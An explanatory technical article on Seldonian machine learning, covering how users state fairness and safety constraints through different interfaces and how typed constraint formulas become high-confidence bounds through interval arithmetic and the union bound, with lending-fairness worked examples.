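# User-written safety constraints for machine learning: how flexible the specification can be and what flexibility costs the algorithm

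## What it means to let a user constrain a learning algorithm

A machine learning algorithm takes data and returns a model, such as a rule that predicts from an application form whether someone will repay a loan. The person who applies the algorithm, the user, is rarely the person who designed it. Users may know very well what an unacceptable model would do in their own field but have no way to stop the algorithm from returning one. Research on user-written safety constraints tries to let users state what counts as unfair or harmful and how much risk of failure they will accept. The algorithm then returns only models that satisfy these constraints with the chosen confidence.

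Take a lender with records of past borrowers. It wants a model that approves or refuses new applicants, and it has one rule: the model must not wrongly refuse creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. The quantity that matters here is the false negative rate (FNR), the share of creditworthy people whom the model refuses. The lender will tolerate a gap of three percentage points, because a rule with no slack at all is very hard to verify from a finite sample. For a model θ, the rule becomes a number:

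g(θ) = FNR(women) − FNR(men) − 0.03

The model is unacceptable when g(θ) is above zero. A function of this kind is a constraint function.

Hiding gender from a model does not ensure that it treats women fairly, although US law pushes lenders to do so. *Improving Fairness in Credit Lending Models using Subgroup Threshold Optimization* (2024) reports an experiment on data from the lender Home Credit in which models without gender denied loans to creditworthy women 1–6% more often. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large US fintech platform and found that its underwriting model, which excluded gender, overestimated the risk of lending to women. Adding race and gender to the model would have corrected the error. The lender therefore needs a way to impose the fairness rule directly.

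### Why standard training gives the lender no handle

Standard training searches a feasible set Θ for a model θ that maximises an objective f(θ). For the lender, Θ might be all scoring rules of a certain shape, and f(θ) the accuracy of θ on future applicants. The algorithm never observes f directly, so it uses an estimate from the data.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) uses a synthetic hiring example to show how a learning algorithm can cause harm that nobody intended. Applicants belong to group A or group B in equal numbers. True aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and a résumé score x equals aptitude plus random noise. Because the scores are noisy, the best straight-line prediction shrinks each one towards the overall average of zero, which gives (2/3)x. Predictions therefore average 2/3 for group A and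 −2/3 for group B, underrating A by a third of a point on average and overrating B by the same amount. The difference between these errors is 0.67 on a scale that runs from −3 to 3. This gap arises even though the groups are the same size, the records contain no bias, and the line does not use group membership. More data would not help, because minimising squared error conflicts with closing the gap.

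A user who wants to intervene can change f or Θ. Changing f means subtracting a penalty, so that the algorithm maximises accuracy minus λ times the gap in false negative rates. The lender knows what a gap of three points means but will find λ hard to choose, because it is an exchange rate between accuracy and fairness and has no unit the lender can interpret. In the hiring example, reducing the average gap to 0.1 required a λ of about 4.9, which Thomas and colleagues could determine only after generating far more data than a user would have.

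Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, describe a search for a penalty that would make a neural network 50% sparse, which took seven full training runs. On a classification task where the average predicted probability of one class had to reach 70%, they tried 20 penalty coefficients across six orders of magnitude and none hit the target, though they concede that a finer grid might well have. For some problems, no coefficient works. One example is minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level ε. The solution is x = arcsin ε, which lies inside the range, but the penalised version always has its minimum at one end of the range, so it either violates the constraint or pushes sin x lower than necessary.

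Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the level directly and letting the optimiser adjust the weight λ as it trains. This solves the problem with λ, but they acknowledge a second defect, which is that a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data. If the training data covers only a few hundred applicants, a model can have no gap in that sample and a large gap among future applicants.

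The lender could instead change Θ so that the algorithm considers only models with g(θ) ≤ 0. But whether a model belongs in that set depends on its error rates over the whole population of applicants, and the lender has only a sample. Chance-constrained programming, an older technique that lets a constraint fail with some small probability, has the same problem because it mostly assumes that the user knows the distribution behind the data. Either way, the lender would have to do a good deal of statistics before training could start. Thomas and colleagues want the algorithm's designer to do that work instead.

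### A constraint on the algorithm

Their device is a requirement of this form:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the entire training data set, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the model the algorithm returns when run on D. The user picks δ, the highest acceptable probability of getting a model that violates the rule, say 0.05. A behavioural constraint consists of the constraint function g and δ.

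The probability in this expression comes from which people happened to end up in the lender's records. A particular loan model either has a gap above three points or it does not, so it makes no sense to say that this model is fair with 95% probability. If many lenders each drew their own sample from the same population and ran the same algorithm, the constraint would allow at most about 5% of them to end up with an unacceptable model. The constraint is therefore a property of the algorithm, and the designer has to make sure it holds before anyone uses the algorithm.

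The probability applies only to the population that produced D. For a lender, that is mostly the people it chose to lend to, since it rarely learns whether others would have repaid. The framework also does not protect anyone from harms that the user did not think to write down, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge. Conformal methods offer a different guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that they keep the expected loss below a chosen level, whereas a behavioural constraint limits the chance of ending up with a bad model.

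### The three design steps

Thomas and colleagues divide the designer's work into three steps. In the first, the designer writes down the goal, and the goal ranges over algorithms instead of models: among all algorithms a under consideration, find one that maximises f(a), subject to

Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every constraint i = 1, …, n.

Here f measures how useful an algorithm is. This is called a Seldonian optimisation problem, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Each constraint holds with its own probability, so a user who needs two rules to hold jointly with 95% probability has to combine them into a single g.

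The second step is to design the interface through which the user tells the algorithm which g to enforce. The designer decides what class of constraint functions the algorithm will accept, and must not require the user to know the value of g(θ) for any model. A tutorial from the group's university, UMass, lists some options: the user can supply a formula for estimating g from data, label past outcomes as acceptable or not, or type a mathematical expression. *Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) describes software that takes a typed expression. To require that a model approve men and women at similar rates, the user enters abs((PR | [Male]) − (PR | [Female])) − 0.15 ≤ 0, where PR is the rate of positive predictions, and sets δ. The software must parse the expression into a tree before it can check the constraint.

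Which statistic a user should type depends on which class the data codes as positive. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D* applies the toolkit to German credit records on 1,000 people and codes *high* credit risk as the positive class. Wrongly refusing a creditworthy woman is therefore a false positive, and a lender who copied the formula above for g would constrain the wrong kind of error.

In the third step, the designer builds an algorithm that satisfies the constraints for every g in the class. Finding the best such algorithm is generally intractable, so the framework requires only that the algorithm satisfy the constraints, and the designer optimizes f as well as possible. An algorithm that satisfies all its behavioural constraints is Seldonian. It is quasi-Seldonian if the proof that it does so relies on reasonable but possibly false assumptions.

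### How an algorithm can keep the promise

There is no single Seldonian algorithm, as UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* stresses, but most published ones share a layout. The algorithm splits the data in two, using one part to choose a single candidate model (candidate selection) and the other for a safety test. If the candidate passes, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise, it returns No Solution Found (NSF). The proportions vary. The first regression algorithm in Thomas and colleagues uses 80% of the data for the safety test, and the German credit tutorial uses 60%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the same layout to train language models.

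The safety test has to get from a sample to a claim about the population, and for this it uses a confidence interval. That is a range which one computes from a sample by a recipe that captures the true value in a stated share of all possible samples. Hoeffding's inequality provides one such recipe. Suppose Z₁, …, Zₘ are independent measurements of some quantity, all lying within a range of width b, with sample mean Z̄. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is no greater than

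Z̄ + b√(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

For the lender, each Z is 1 if the model refuses a given creditworthy woman and 0 if it approves her, so b = 1 and the true mean is the false negative rate for women. The formula requires only that the Z values be independent and lie in a known range, so an algorithm that relies on it can be Seldonian without qualification.

The lender's rule involves two unknown rates, so the test needs an upper bound for women and a lower bound for men, and both have to be right at once. The union bound (also called Boole's inequality) handles this. For any two events,

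Pr(A or B) ≤ Pr(A) + Pr(B)

If each of two bounds fails with probability at most δ/2, the chance that at least one fails is at most δ. With k bounds, each is allowed a failure probability of at most δ/k.

In an invented example, the safety data contain 5,000 creditworthy women and 5,000 creditworthy men, and the candidate model refuses 11% of the women and 10% of the men. With δ = 0.05, each bound gets 0.025, and Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of about 1.9 points per group. The observed gap is one point, but the largest gap consistent with both bounds is about 4.8 points. This exceeds the permitted three points, so the algorithm returns NSF. At the same refusal rates, the candidate would need roughly 18,400 people in each group to pass.

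Student's t-test gives a tighter bound. Its upper bound is Z̄ + (σ/√m)·t, where σ is the sample standard deviation and t is a percentile of Student's t-distribution. On the same 10,000 people, the upper bound on the gap is about 2.7 points, so the candidate passes. However, the formula assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples but almost never exactly true. An algorithm that uses this formula is quasi-Seldonian. Thomas and colleagues defend its use on the grounds that high-risk medical research relies on the same tests, but they warn that users may not know which false assumptions an algorithm relies on. The approximation is good for a rate near 10% and thousands of people, but it could be poor for a rare error in a small subgroup.

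The union bound also explains why the algorithm tests only one model, and on data it has not used before. If it checked every model on the same data and returned the most accurate one that passed, each unfair model would have up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, and those chances can add up. With 20 unfair models, the bound on the chance that at least one passes reaches 100%, which guarantees nothing. Because the algorithm chooses its candidate on separate data, it needs only one test, however many models it searched.

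The designer can keep this promise only because the algorithm may return NSF. A designer who accepts constraints in advance cannot rule out that a user will ask for two contradictory things, or for 99.9% confidence from a few hundred records. Returning NSF counts as satisfying every constraint, so an algorithm that always returns it is trivially Seldonian, though useless. An NSF result suits the lender if it already has a lending procedure to fall back on, but works poorly for anyone who must have a new model today.

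δ limits the share of all runs in which the algorithm returns a bad model, not the share of returned models that are bad. If an algorithm's candidates were always slightly unfair, it would return NSF in at least 95% of runs, and the guarantee would hold even though every model it did return would break the rule. How much a user can trust a model that passes the test therefore depends partly on how good candidate selection is.

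The lender's rule was easy for the designer to support because a false negative rate is an average of zeros and ones. Its range is known, each applicant supplies one measurement, and Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. The next user might write a ratio of two rates, which is not itself an average, or a limit that must hold in each of forty branches, or a plain English sentence. Before seeing any of these constraints, the designer has to build a way to estimate and bound every quantity the interface lets users constrain, and to search for models that satisfy the constraints. How much more data and computing time does each wider class of constraints require, and how much does it weaken the guarantee?

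## Which constraints a user can state: kinds of interface compared

An interface's expressiveness is the size of the class of constraint functions it admits. These classes are usually infinite, so they are compared by inclusion rather than by counting their members. Interface A is more expressive than interface B if users of A can state every rule that users of B can, and at least one more. Two functions represent the same rule if they are positive for exactly the same models. Some pairs of interfaces cannot be ranked this way, because each admits a rule that the other excludes.

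More expressive interfaces are often harder to use. Anyone can press a button to mark an outcome as bad, but users can express very few constraints that way. An interface that accepts any Python function lets them express many more, but only if they can program.

A more expressive interface also doesn't help the user pick the right rule. *OmniFair* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2021) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called it unfair to Black defendants, and its developer, Northpointe, replied that it was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants. A user who can state both definitions of fairness must still choose between them. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) presents RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm that lets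 users construct their own fairness definitions. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, similarly objected that the algorithm makes a model adhere to statistical properties, and that calling the result "fair" claims too much. The objection seems right, and it applies to every interface below.

### Menus and labels

The simplest interface is a list of ready-made definitions. Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Interface GUI documentation* describes five buttons:

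- demographic parity (equal approval rates)
- disparate impact (the ratio of those rates)
- equal opportunity (equal false negative rates)
- predictive equality (equal false positive rates)
- equalized odds (both error rates equal)

The user has to know which definition suits the problem and how much slack to allow. The designer has to work out an estimate and a bound for each definition in advance. If the lender had only the buttons, it would choose equal opportunity. That is stricter than the rule the lender wanted, because it limits the gap in both directions and so also forbids refusing creditworthy men more often.

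Many fair-classification methods let users choose only from a fixed list of constraints, and some of these lists include all of another method's options. According to Zhang and colleagues, two early methods that alter the training data handle only equal approval rates. Two later methods also handle overall error rates, false positive rates and false negative rates. Another method adds to these two rates that are conditioned on the model's prediction, such as the share of approved applicants who fail to repay.

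Instead of choosing a definition, the user can label outcomes, with 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for any other. If U is the event that a bad outcome occurs, the algorithm can enforce

g(θ) = Pr(U | θ) − Pr(U | θ_cur)

where θ_cur is the model now in use. A new model must then cause harm no more often than the old one. The user can also replace the second term with a fixed limit p. UMass' *Advanced Topics* tutorial explains that the labour varies with the kind of problem. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its actions, the user labels only what happened. In classification the user may have to judge every possible prediction for every person in the data. Regression allows infinitely many predictions, so the user has to write a function that does the labelling.

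Labels suit harms that people can easily recognise but struggle to describe. Hoag and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger during a match in 2022. A non-expert watching the game could easily label it as harmful, but would struggle to write a formula that forbids the injury. The formula might have to include forces, positions and the location of the child's hand. Hoag and colleagues write that their toolkit should let users specify such harms, but its drag-and-drop interface has no block for this injury.

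A label judges one outcome at a time, and the algorithm can only limit how often the bad label occurs. This excludes treatment equality, a fairness definition that compares the mix of errors in two groups. Let FN be the share of a group's applicants who are creditworthy and refused, and FP the share who are not creditworthy and approved. Treatment equality asks for

|FN(women)/FP(women) − FN(men)/FP(men)| − ε ≤ 0

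No applicant's outcome is a ratio of this kind, and no labelling of single outcomes has this quantity as its average.

### Estimators supplied by the user

The user can instead supply an unbiased estimator of g, a function ĝ that takes the data and a model and returns numbers whose expected value is g(θ). Labels are a special case. For the lender's rule, the user could pair each creditworthy woman in the data with a creditworthy man. For each pair, ĝ starts at 0, adds 1 if the model refuses the woman, subtracts 1 if it refuses the man, and then subtracts 0.03. The designer has little to build for the safety test, because one bound on an average covers every constraint. But the user has to know enough statistics to find ĝ, and some functions have no unbiased estimator.

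A standard deviation is one such function. Suppose the data cover n applicants, each with probability p of being someone the model refuses. Any sequence of results with k refusals has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The expected value of any statistic is a weighted sum of such terms, so it is a polynomial in p. The standard deviation of the decision is √(p(1 − p)), which is not a polynomial, so no statistic has that expected value for every p. The same argument rules out a ratio of two rates and the absolute gap between two rates, which appears in the toolkit's example of demographic parity.

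Users can often get round this with some algebra. Requiring a standard deviation to be at most c is the same as requiring the variance to be at most c², and the variance does have an unbiased estimator: half the squared difference between two independent measurements. For treatment equality, the user can multiply through by both denominators (assuming neither is zero) and split the absolute value into two constraints. The first is

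FN(women)·FP(men) − FN(men)·FP(women) − ε·FP(women)·FP(men) ≤ 0

and the second exchanges women and men. Every product takes one factor from each group, so a random woman paired with a random man gives an unbiased estimate. The interface therefore admits treatment equality after all, but only for users who think of this.

The trick does not work for a rule that contains "or". Suppose the lender can tolerate a high rate p of refusing good applicants or a high rate q of approving bad ones, but not both, so the rule is p ≤ a or q ≤ b. To express this rule, an estimator's expected value, which is a polynomial in p and q, would have to change sign as p crosses a whenever q is above b. But such a polynomial also changes sign at p = a for values of q below b, where p should make no difference. Adding constraints does not help, because each one can only exclude more models.

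### Formulas over base variables

Stephen Giguere, a member of the group that developed the Seldonian framework, proposed a way to avoid estimating g directly. The designer defines a set of base variables, such as the false negative rate for men, each with its own estimator. The user types a formula that combines them, and the software turns intervals on the base variables into a bound on g, as the next section explains. Only the base variables need unbiased estimators, so the user can include ratios and absolute values in the formula without reformulating them.

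The toolkit's drag-and-drop interface uses this design. Users build an expression from blocks of four types:

- measure functions, such as the positive rate
- the operators +, −, × and ÷
- the functions min, max, abs and exp, which users can nest to any depth
- constants

Users can restrict a measure to a group, and listing several attributes combines them with AND, so (FPR | [female, race_white]) is the false positive rate for white women. The five buttons fill in expressions that the user can then edit, so the menu offers only some of the constraints this language can express. The lender can state both its one-sided rule and the "or" rule, which it writes as min(p − a, q − b) ≤ 0.

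The user no longer needs to know how to estimate each statistic but does need to know exactly what it measures. For example, treatment equality compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives across groups, but a user might well type FNR/FPR, which is a ratio of error rates. Suppose a model has a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 20% for both women and men, so FNR/FPR is the same for both. If 900 of 1,000 women are creditworthy but only 500 of 1,000 men are, the model wrongly refuses 90 women and wrongly approves 20, a ratio of 4.5. For men the figures are 50 and 100, a ratio of 0.5. To state treatment equality directly, the user needs base variables that count errors per applicant.

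A user can limit a standard deviation even though the interface has no square-root block. If the designer provides the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean error, the user can write MSE − (mean error)² − c² ≤ 0, which limits the standard deviation of the prediction errors to c.

The toolkit's measure functions cannot express the causal discrimination rate, which is the share of applicants for whom the model's decision would change if only the gender in their record were changed. These functions summarise a model's behaviour on the records as they are, whereas this rate requires running the model on altered records. The obstacle is entirely in the interface, because the algorithm could run the model twice for each applicant without any data on who repaid. It would score each applicant 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match, and Hoeffding's inequality can bound the average of these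 scores.

Being able to state this rule might not help the lender. A model that never receives gender as an input has a causal discrimination rate of zero, but in the Home Credit experiment such models still refused creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men.

### Programs written by the user

UMass suggests two extensions that would let users constrain the causal discrimination rate. Users could supply unbiased estimators for new base variables, or base variables together with their own method for computing a confidence interval. A formula could then express every rule that a user can state with a label or an estimator. But a single base variable may also contain the whole constraint as an arbitrary program, in which case the formula adds almost nothing.

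The designer of such an interface only has to run the user's code and search for models that pass the safety test. The user has to prove that the interval is valid. If the proof is wrong, the algorithm can return an unacceptable model far more often than δ allows, and the safety test would not detect the error.

Even a constraint written as an arbitrary program can use only the available data. The lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot limit the false negative rate among all applicants, whatever code it writes. In the chess example, a program can read labels from a file, but someone must first watch the games to produce them.

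### Declarative systems outside the Seldonian line

OmniFair shows what a designer can gain by restricting the language. The user supplies a function that sorts people into groups, a metric f and a tolerance ε, and the system limits the difference in f between any two groups to ε. Groups may overlap, and users can define them however they like. Zhang and colleagues wanted the system to work with any existing learning algorithm, about which they assume only that it maximises accuracy. They therefore require f to be a weighted count of correct predictions:

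f(h, G) = Σ cᵢ·1(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ) + c₀

Here h is the model, the sum runs over the members of group G, and the indicator 1(·) equals 1 when the prediction is correct. This form can express metrics other than accuracy, such as the approval rate. Suppose six of the ten applicants in a group are creditworthy, and the model approves five of those six and one of the other four. To get the approval rate, the user sets cᵢ to 1/10 for creditworthy applicants and −1/10 for the others, and c₀ to 4/10. The model is right about five of the creditworthy applicants and three of the others, so f = 5/10 − 3/10 + 4/10 = 6/10, which matches the six approvals out of ten.

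Because accuracy is also a count of correct predictions, OmniFair can combine accuracy and the constraint into one weighted count. It trains the ordinary algorithm on reweighted data, giving each person in the first group a weight of 1 + Nλcᵢ and each person in the second a weight of 1 − Nλcᵢ. With N = 10,000 records, 2,000 creditworthy women, 4,000 creditworthy men and λ = 0.05, a rule about false negatives would give each of those women a weight of 1.25 and each of those men 0.875. The user never sees λ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap moves in one direction as λ grows, so the right value is quick to find. In their own tests, OmniFair ran up to 270 times faster than methods that modify the training procedure.

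The restriction is looser than it looks. Some metrics, such as the share of approved applicants who fail to repay, have a denominator that depends on the model, so their coefficients do too. Zhang and colleagues allow this, and a user could use it to write treatment equality, or almost anything else, as a weighted sum. But the system can then no longer solve the problem exactly. Instead, it changes λ in tiny steps and computes each new set of weights from the previous model, assuming that the predictions have barely changed.

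OmniFair handles only yes-or-no predictions and cannot limit the ratio of a metric between two groups. The number of constraints also grows quickly with the number of groups, and ten groups formed from race and gender produce 45 pairwise constraints. OmniFair differs most from a Seldonian algorithm in its guarantee. It checks the constraints on validation data, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the model may violate them on new data.

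*Fairness-Aware Programming* (Albarghouthi and Vinitsky, 2019) lets programmers attach a rule to any decision-making function, whether handwritten or learned. The idea grew out of program verification, where *FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) had already treated fairness definitions as probabilistic properties that a tool could verify. In the newer system, a programmer might require the selection rate for minority applicants to be more than 0.8 times the rate for everyone else. Rules can combine averages with arithmetic and join inequalities with "and" or "or". Unlike the toolkit's blocks, they can also compare two decisions, for example by limiting how often similar applicants receive different answers.

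This system monitors a function's decisions as they happen, without training a model, and raises an alarm when the data show with enough confidence that the function has broken the rule. The burden of proof is therefore the reverse of that in Seldonian algorithms, which keep a model out of use until the data show that it complies. In one simulation, the rule required qualified women to receive a high-salary prediction at least 0.9 times as often as qualified men. The true ratio was about 0.7, and the monitor needed about 8,000 decisions to report a violation with 85% confidence.

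A monitor has access only to decisions that were actually made. It cannot test how a decision would change if the record were altered, so Albarghouthi and Vinitsky exclude causal definitions. They also exclude definitions that depend on the true outcome, which nobody knows when the decision is made. The lender's original rule is one of these, so neither this language nor the toolkit's can express everything the other can.

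The table applies four hard cases to each interface.

| Interface | Treatment equality | Limit on a standard deviation | Causal discrimination rate | Chess robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-button menu | No | No | No | No |
| Outcome labels | No | No | No | Yes |
| User's own estimator | After clearing denominators | After squaring | Yes | With labels |
| Formulas, built-in base variables | If errors per applicant are available | After squaring | No | No |
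| Formulas with user's own base variables, or programs | Yes | Yes | Yes | With labels |
| OmniFair, coefficients independent of the model | No | No | No | No |
| Fairness-aware programming | No | For decisions only, after squaring | No | No |

*Online Fairness Auditing through Iterative Refinement* (Maneriker, Burley and Parthasarathy, 2023) describes AVOIR, a later monitor that fills one of these gaps. It supports equal opportunity, so it covers rules about wrongly refused applicants. But its grammar has no way to compare two decisions, so it cannot express everything its predecessor can. AVOIR can also show which term of a formula caused a violation, such as the numerator or denominator of a ratio. The basic Seldonian algorithm gives no comparable explanation when it returns NSF, and UMass list this as an open problem.

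Several papers from 2025 and 2026 fix a family of constraints and focus on enforcing it. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) works with constraints on prediction rates and claims that these cover all group fairness measures. That claim is too broad if the constraints must be linear in the rates, because treatment equality compares ratios whose denominators depend on the model. With ten groups and two classes, even simple definitions become many constraints in this form, 20 for demographic parity and 40 for equalized odds. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), most approaches still assume a small, fixed set of groups, and exact methods need extra integer variables to count the errors in each group.

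*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) finds no standard, widely accepted way to train deep networks under constraints. RobinHood accepts a broad range of fairness metrics but finds its models by black-box search, which tries candidates without using the structure of the constraint. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) criticises this search as hard to apply to large data sets with many features.

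## How a typed formula becomes a bound the algorithm can check

Giguere's interface needs statistics only for the base variables. It then uses ordinary arithmetic to compute a bound on the whole formula, and the same short list of rules covers every formula a user can type.

### What the user can type

The Seldonian Toolkit accepts typed formulas as constraint strings, which follow Python's syntax and use the same elements as the drag-and-drop blocks. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, a string can also contain one inequality sign, <= or >=. The software moves everything to one side to get the form g ≤ 0, so Mean_Squared_Error <= 4.0 and 4.0 >= Mean_Squared_Error mean the same thing. So does Mean_Squared_Error - 4.0, because the software treats a string with no inequality sign as if it ended in "<= 0". A user who wants a true positive rate of at least 0.88 could therefore mistakenly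 type TPR - 0.88, which requires the rate to be at most 0.88. The correct string is 0.88 <= TPR. Strict inequalities, a lone equals sign and double inequalities all produce an error.

The available measure functions depend on the type of problem, and Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.zhat_funcs* lists their estimators. In classification, the user can constrain the positive and negative rates, the true and false positive rates, the true and false negative rates, accuracy, and the chance that the model puts members of one class into another. In regression, the user can constrain the error and the squared error. In reinforcement learning, the user can constrain J_pi_new, the expected performance of the new policy. The software estimates it by importance sampling, which gives each past episode more weight if the new policy is more likely than the old one to produce it.

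When a user restricts a measure function to several groups, the software always combines them with AND, never OR. A lender who wants to treat applicants under 25 or over 65 as one group therefore has to add a column for that group. Group restrictions work only in supervised learning.

The string for demographic parity subtracts one group's positive rate from the other's, whereas disparate impact uses their ratio. With a minimum ratio of 0.8, disparate impact looks like this:

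0.8 - min((PR | [M])/(PR | [F]), (PR | [F])/(PR | [M]))

The min picks the smaller of the two ratios, so neither group's positive rate can fall below 80% of the other's.

Users can edit these strings freely. Seldonian ML's German credit tutorial replaces (PR | [F]) with (PR), the positive rate for everyone, to match the definition in Fairlearn, a fairness library that compares each group with the overall average. That edit makes the rule looser. Suppose a model has a positive rate of 50% for men and 41% for women, with equal numbers of each. The women's rate is 0.82 times the men's, which violates a minimum of 0.9. The overall rate of 45.5% is 0.91 times the men's, so the same model satisfies the edited rule.

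### From string to tree

Suppose the lender decides to limit the gap in false negative rates to ten points in either direction. If its data codes creditworthy applicants as the positive class, it types

abs((FNR | [M]) - (FNR | [F])) <= 0.1

and sets δ = 0.05. The software rewrites the string as

g = |FNR_men − FNR_women| − 0.1

and uses Python's own parser to break it into operations, from which it builds a parse tree:

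- minus (the root)
  - absolute value
    - minus
      - FNR_men
      - FNR_women
  - 0.1

The two rates are base variables, and 0.1 is a constant. Before computing anything, the software works out which bounds it needs on each part of the formula. Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.parse_tree.ParseTree* describes this as a search down from the root, where only the upper bound matters. An upper bound on a difference requires an upper bound on the first term and a lower bound on the second. An absolute value can be large because its contents are far above or below zero, so it requires both bounds on them. The lender's new rule therefore requires both bounds on each rate, while its original one-sided rule required only an upper bound for women and a lower bound for men.

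Next, the software divides δ equally among the distinct base variables, unless users supply their own weights. Here each rate gets δ/2, and if the software splits that evenly between the two ends of the interval, each end gets δ/4, or 0.0125.

The software now uses the held-out data to bound each base variable. It selects the rows for that variable's group, calculates one estimate per person and turns these estimates into an interval with Hoeffding's inequality, Student's t-test or some other method. Then it moves up the tree, computing each node's interval from the intervals of the nodes below it.

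### Rules for combining intervals

Suppose a lies between l₁ and u₁, and b lies between l₂ and u₂. The examples use a in [0.1, 0.3] and b in [0.2, 0.5].

| Expression | Lower end | Upper end | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | l₁ + l₂ | u₁ + u₂ | [0.3, 0.8] |
| a − b | l₁ − u₂ | u₁ − l₂ | [−0.4, 0.1] |
| a × b | smallest of l₁l₂, l₁u₂, u₁l₂, u₁u₂ | largest of the same four | [0.02, 0.15] |
| 1/b, if the interval excludes zero | 1/u₂ | 1/l₂ | [2, 5] |
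| abs(a), if the interval excludes zero | smaller of abs(l₁) and abs(u₁) | larger of the two | [0.1, 0.3] |
| abs(a), if the interval contains zero | 0 | larger of abs(l₁) and abs(u₁) | [−0.4, 0.1] becomes [0, 0.4] |
| max(a, b) | max(l₁, l₂) | max(u₁, u₂) | [0.2, 0.5] |

The product rule checks four combinations of endpoints because multiplying by a negative number reverses their order. Division is multiplication by an inverse, and min works like max. Since exp always increases, the software only has to apply it to both ends of the interval, and a designer could add any other increasing function in the same way. The toolkit's parser also has rules for logarithms and powers.

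The max function lets a user combine two rules into one constraint, because max(g₁, g₂) is at or below zero exactly when both g₁ and g₂ are. In the toolkit's drag-and-drop interface, max takes only two arguments, so a user combining three rules has to put one max inside another.

### The lender's rule worked through

Suppose the held-out data contain 2,000 creditworthy men and 2,000 creditworthy women, and the candidate model refuses 18% of the men and 15% of the women. With 0.0125 for each end, Hoeffding's margin is

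√(ln(1/0.0125) / (2 × 2,000)) ≈ 0.0331

The interval for men is [0.1469, 0.2131] and the interval for women is [0.1169, 0.1831]. The software then works up the tree:

- The difference lies between 0.1469 − 0.1831 and 0.2131 − 0.1169, which is [−0.036, 0.096].
- This interval contains zero, so the absolute value lies in [0, 0.096].
- Subtracting 0.1 gives [−0.1, −0.004].

The upper bound on g is about −0.004. This is below zero, so the model passes, but only just.

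When a result is this close, the way the software divides δ can change it. *Variants*, a page of documentation for another Seldonian codebase, describes a naive method that halves δ at every operator with two inputs. In the lender's tree, the root would then give half of δ to the constant 0.1, which has no uncertainty. Each end of each rate's interval would get δ/8 instead of δ/4, and the margin would grow to 0.0356. The upper bound on g would be about +0.001, so the algorithm would return NSF for the same model and data.

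The codebase has an option that gives constants no share of δ. Another option adds together the shares of a variable that appears several times. If the naive method would give a variable's three appearances δ/2, δ/4 and δ/8, the software can instead compute one interval with 7δ/8, replacing three wider intervals.

Once the software has stopped wasting δ, dividing it more cleverly gains little, because Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the square root of ln(1/δ), which changes slowly with δ. Suppose the lender had 3,800 creditworthy men but only 200 creditworthy women. With equal shares of δ, the two margins add up to 12.9 percentage points, most of it from the women's rate. Giving the women's rate 80% of δ reduces the total only to 12.5 points. The user would also have to choose the shares without looking at the model's results on the held-out data, since otherwise they could try different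 shares until the model passed.

### Why the bound holds

The proof has two parts. The first concerns a fixed model θ and shows that

Pr(g(θ) > U) ≤ δ

where U is the upper end of the interval at the root. This is Lemma 1 in the proof for RobinHood.

Suppose the formula has d distinct base variables, and each one's interval misses the true value with probability at most δ/d. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses is at most d × δ/d = δ.

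Suppose every base variable lies inside its interval. Constants are known exactly. Each rule in the table produces an interval containing every result the operation could give for inputs within their intervals, so if the intervals below a node contain the true values, the node's interval does too. Applying this at each node up to the root shows that the root interval contains g(θ), so g(θ) ≤ U. The bound can fail only if some base variable lies outside its interval, which happens with probability at most δ.

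The base variables do not have to be independent, because the union bound holds for any events. The operators use up none of δ, so a formula with two base variables divides δ the same way whether it has one operator or fifty.

The second part, RobinHood's Theorem 1, extends the result to the model that the algorithm returns. Let θ_c be the candidate and U(θ_c) the bound computed from the held-out data. The algorithm returns θ_c if U(θ_c) ≤ 0 and NSF otherwise. If it returns a model that violates the constraint, then g(θ_c) > 0 even though U(θ_c) ≤ 0. That means g(θ_c) > U(θ_c), so

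Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) ≤ Pr(g(θ_c) > U(θ_c)) ≤ δ

The last inequality comes from the lemma, which applies to a fixed model. The candidate depends only on the candidate-selection data, so it is fixed before the algorithm uses the held-out data, and the lemma applies. The probability of satisfying the constraint is therefore at least 1 − δ, as the behavioural constraint requires.

The same argument applies whether the algorithm bounds the base variables with Hoeffding's inequality or Student's t-test, so the choice of bound alone determines whether the algorithm is Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian.

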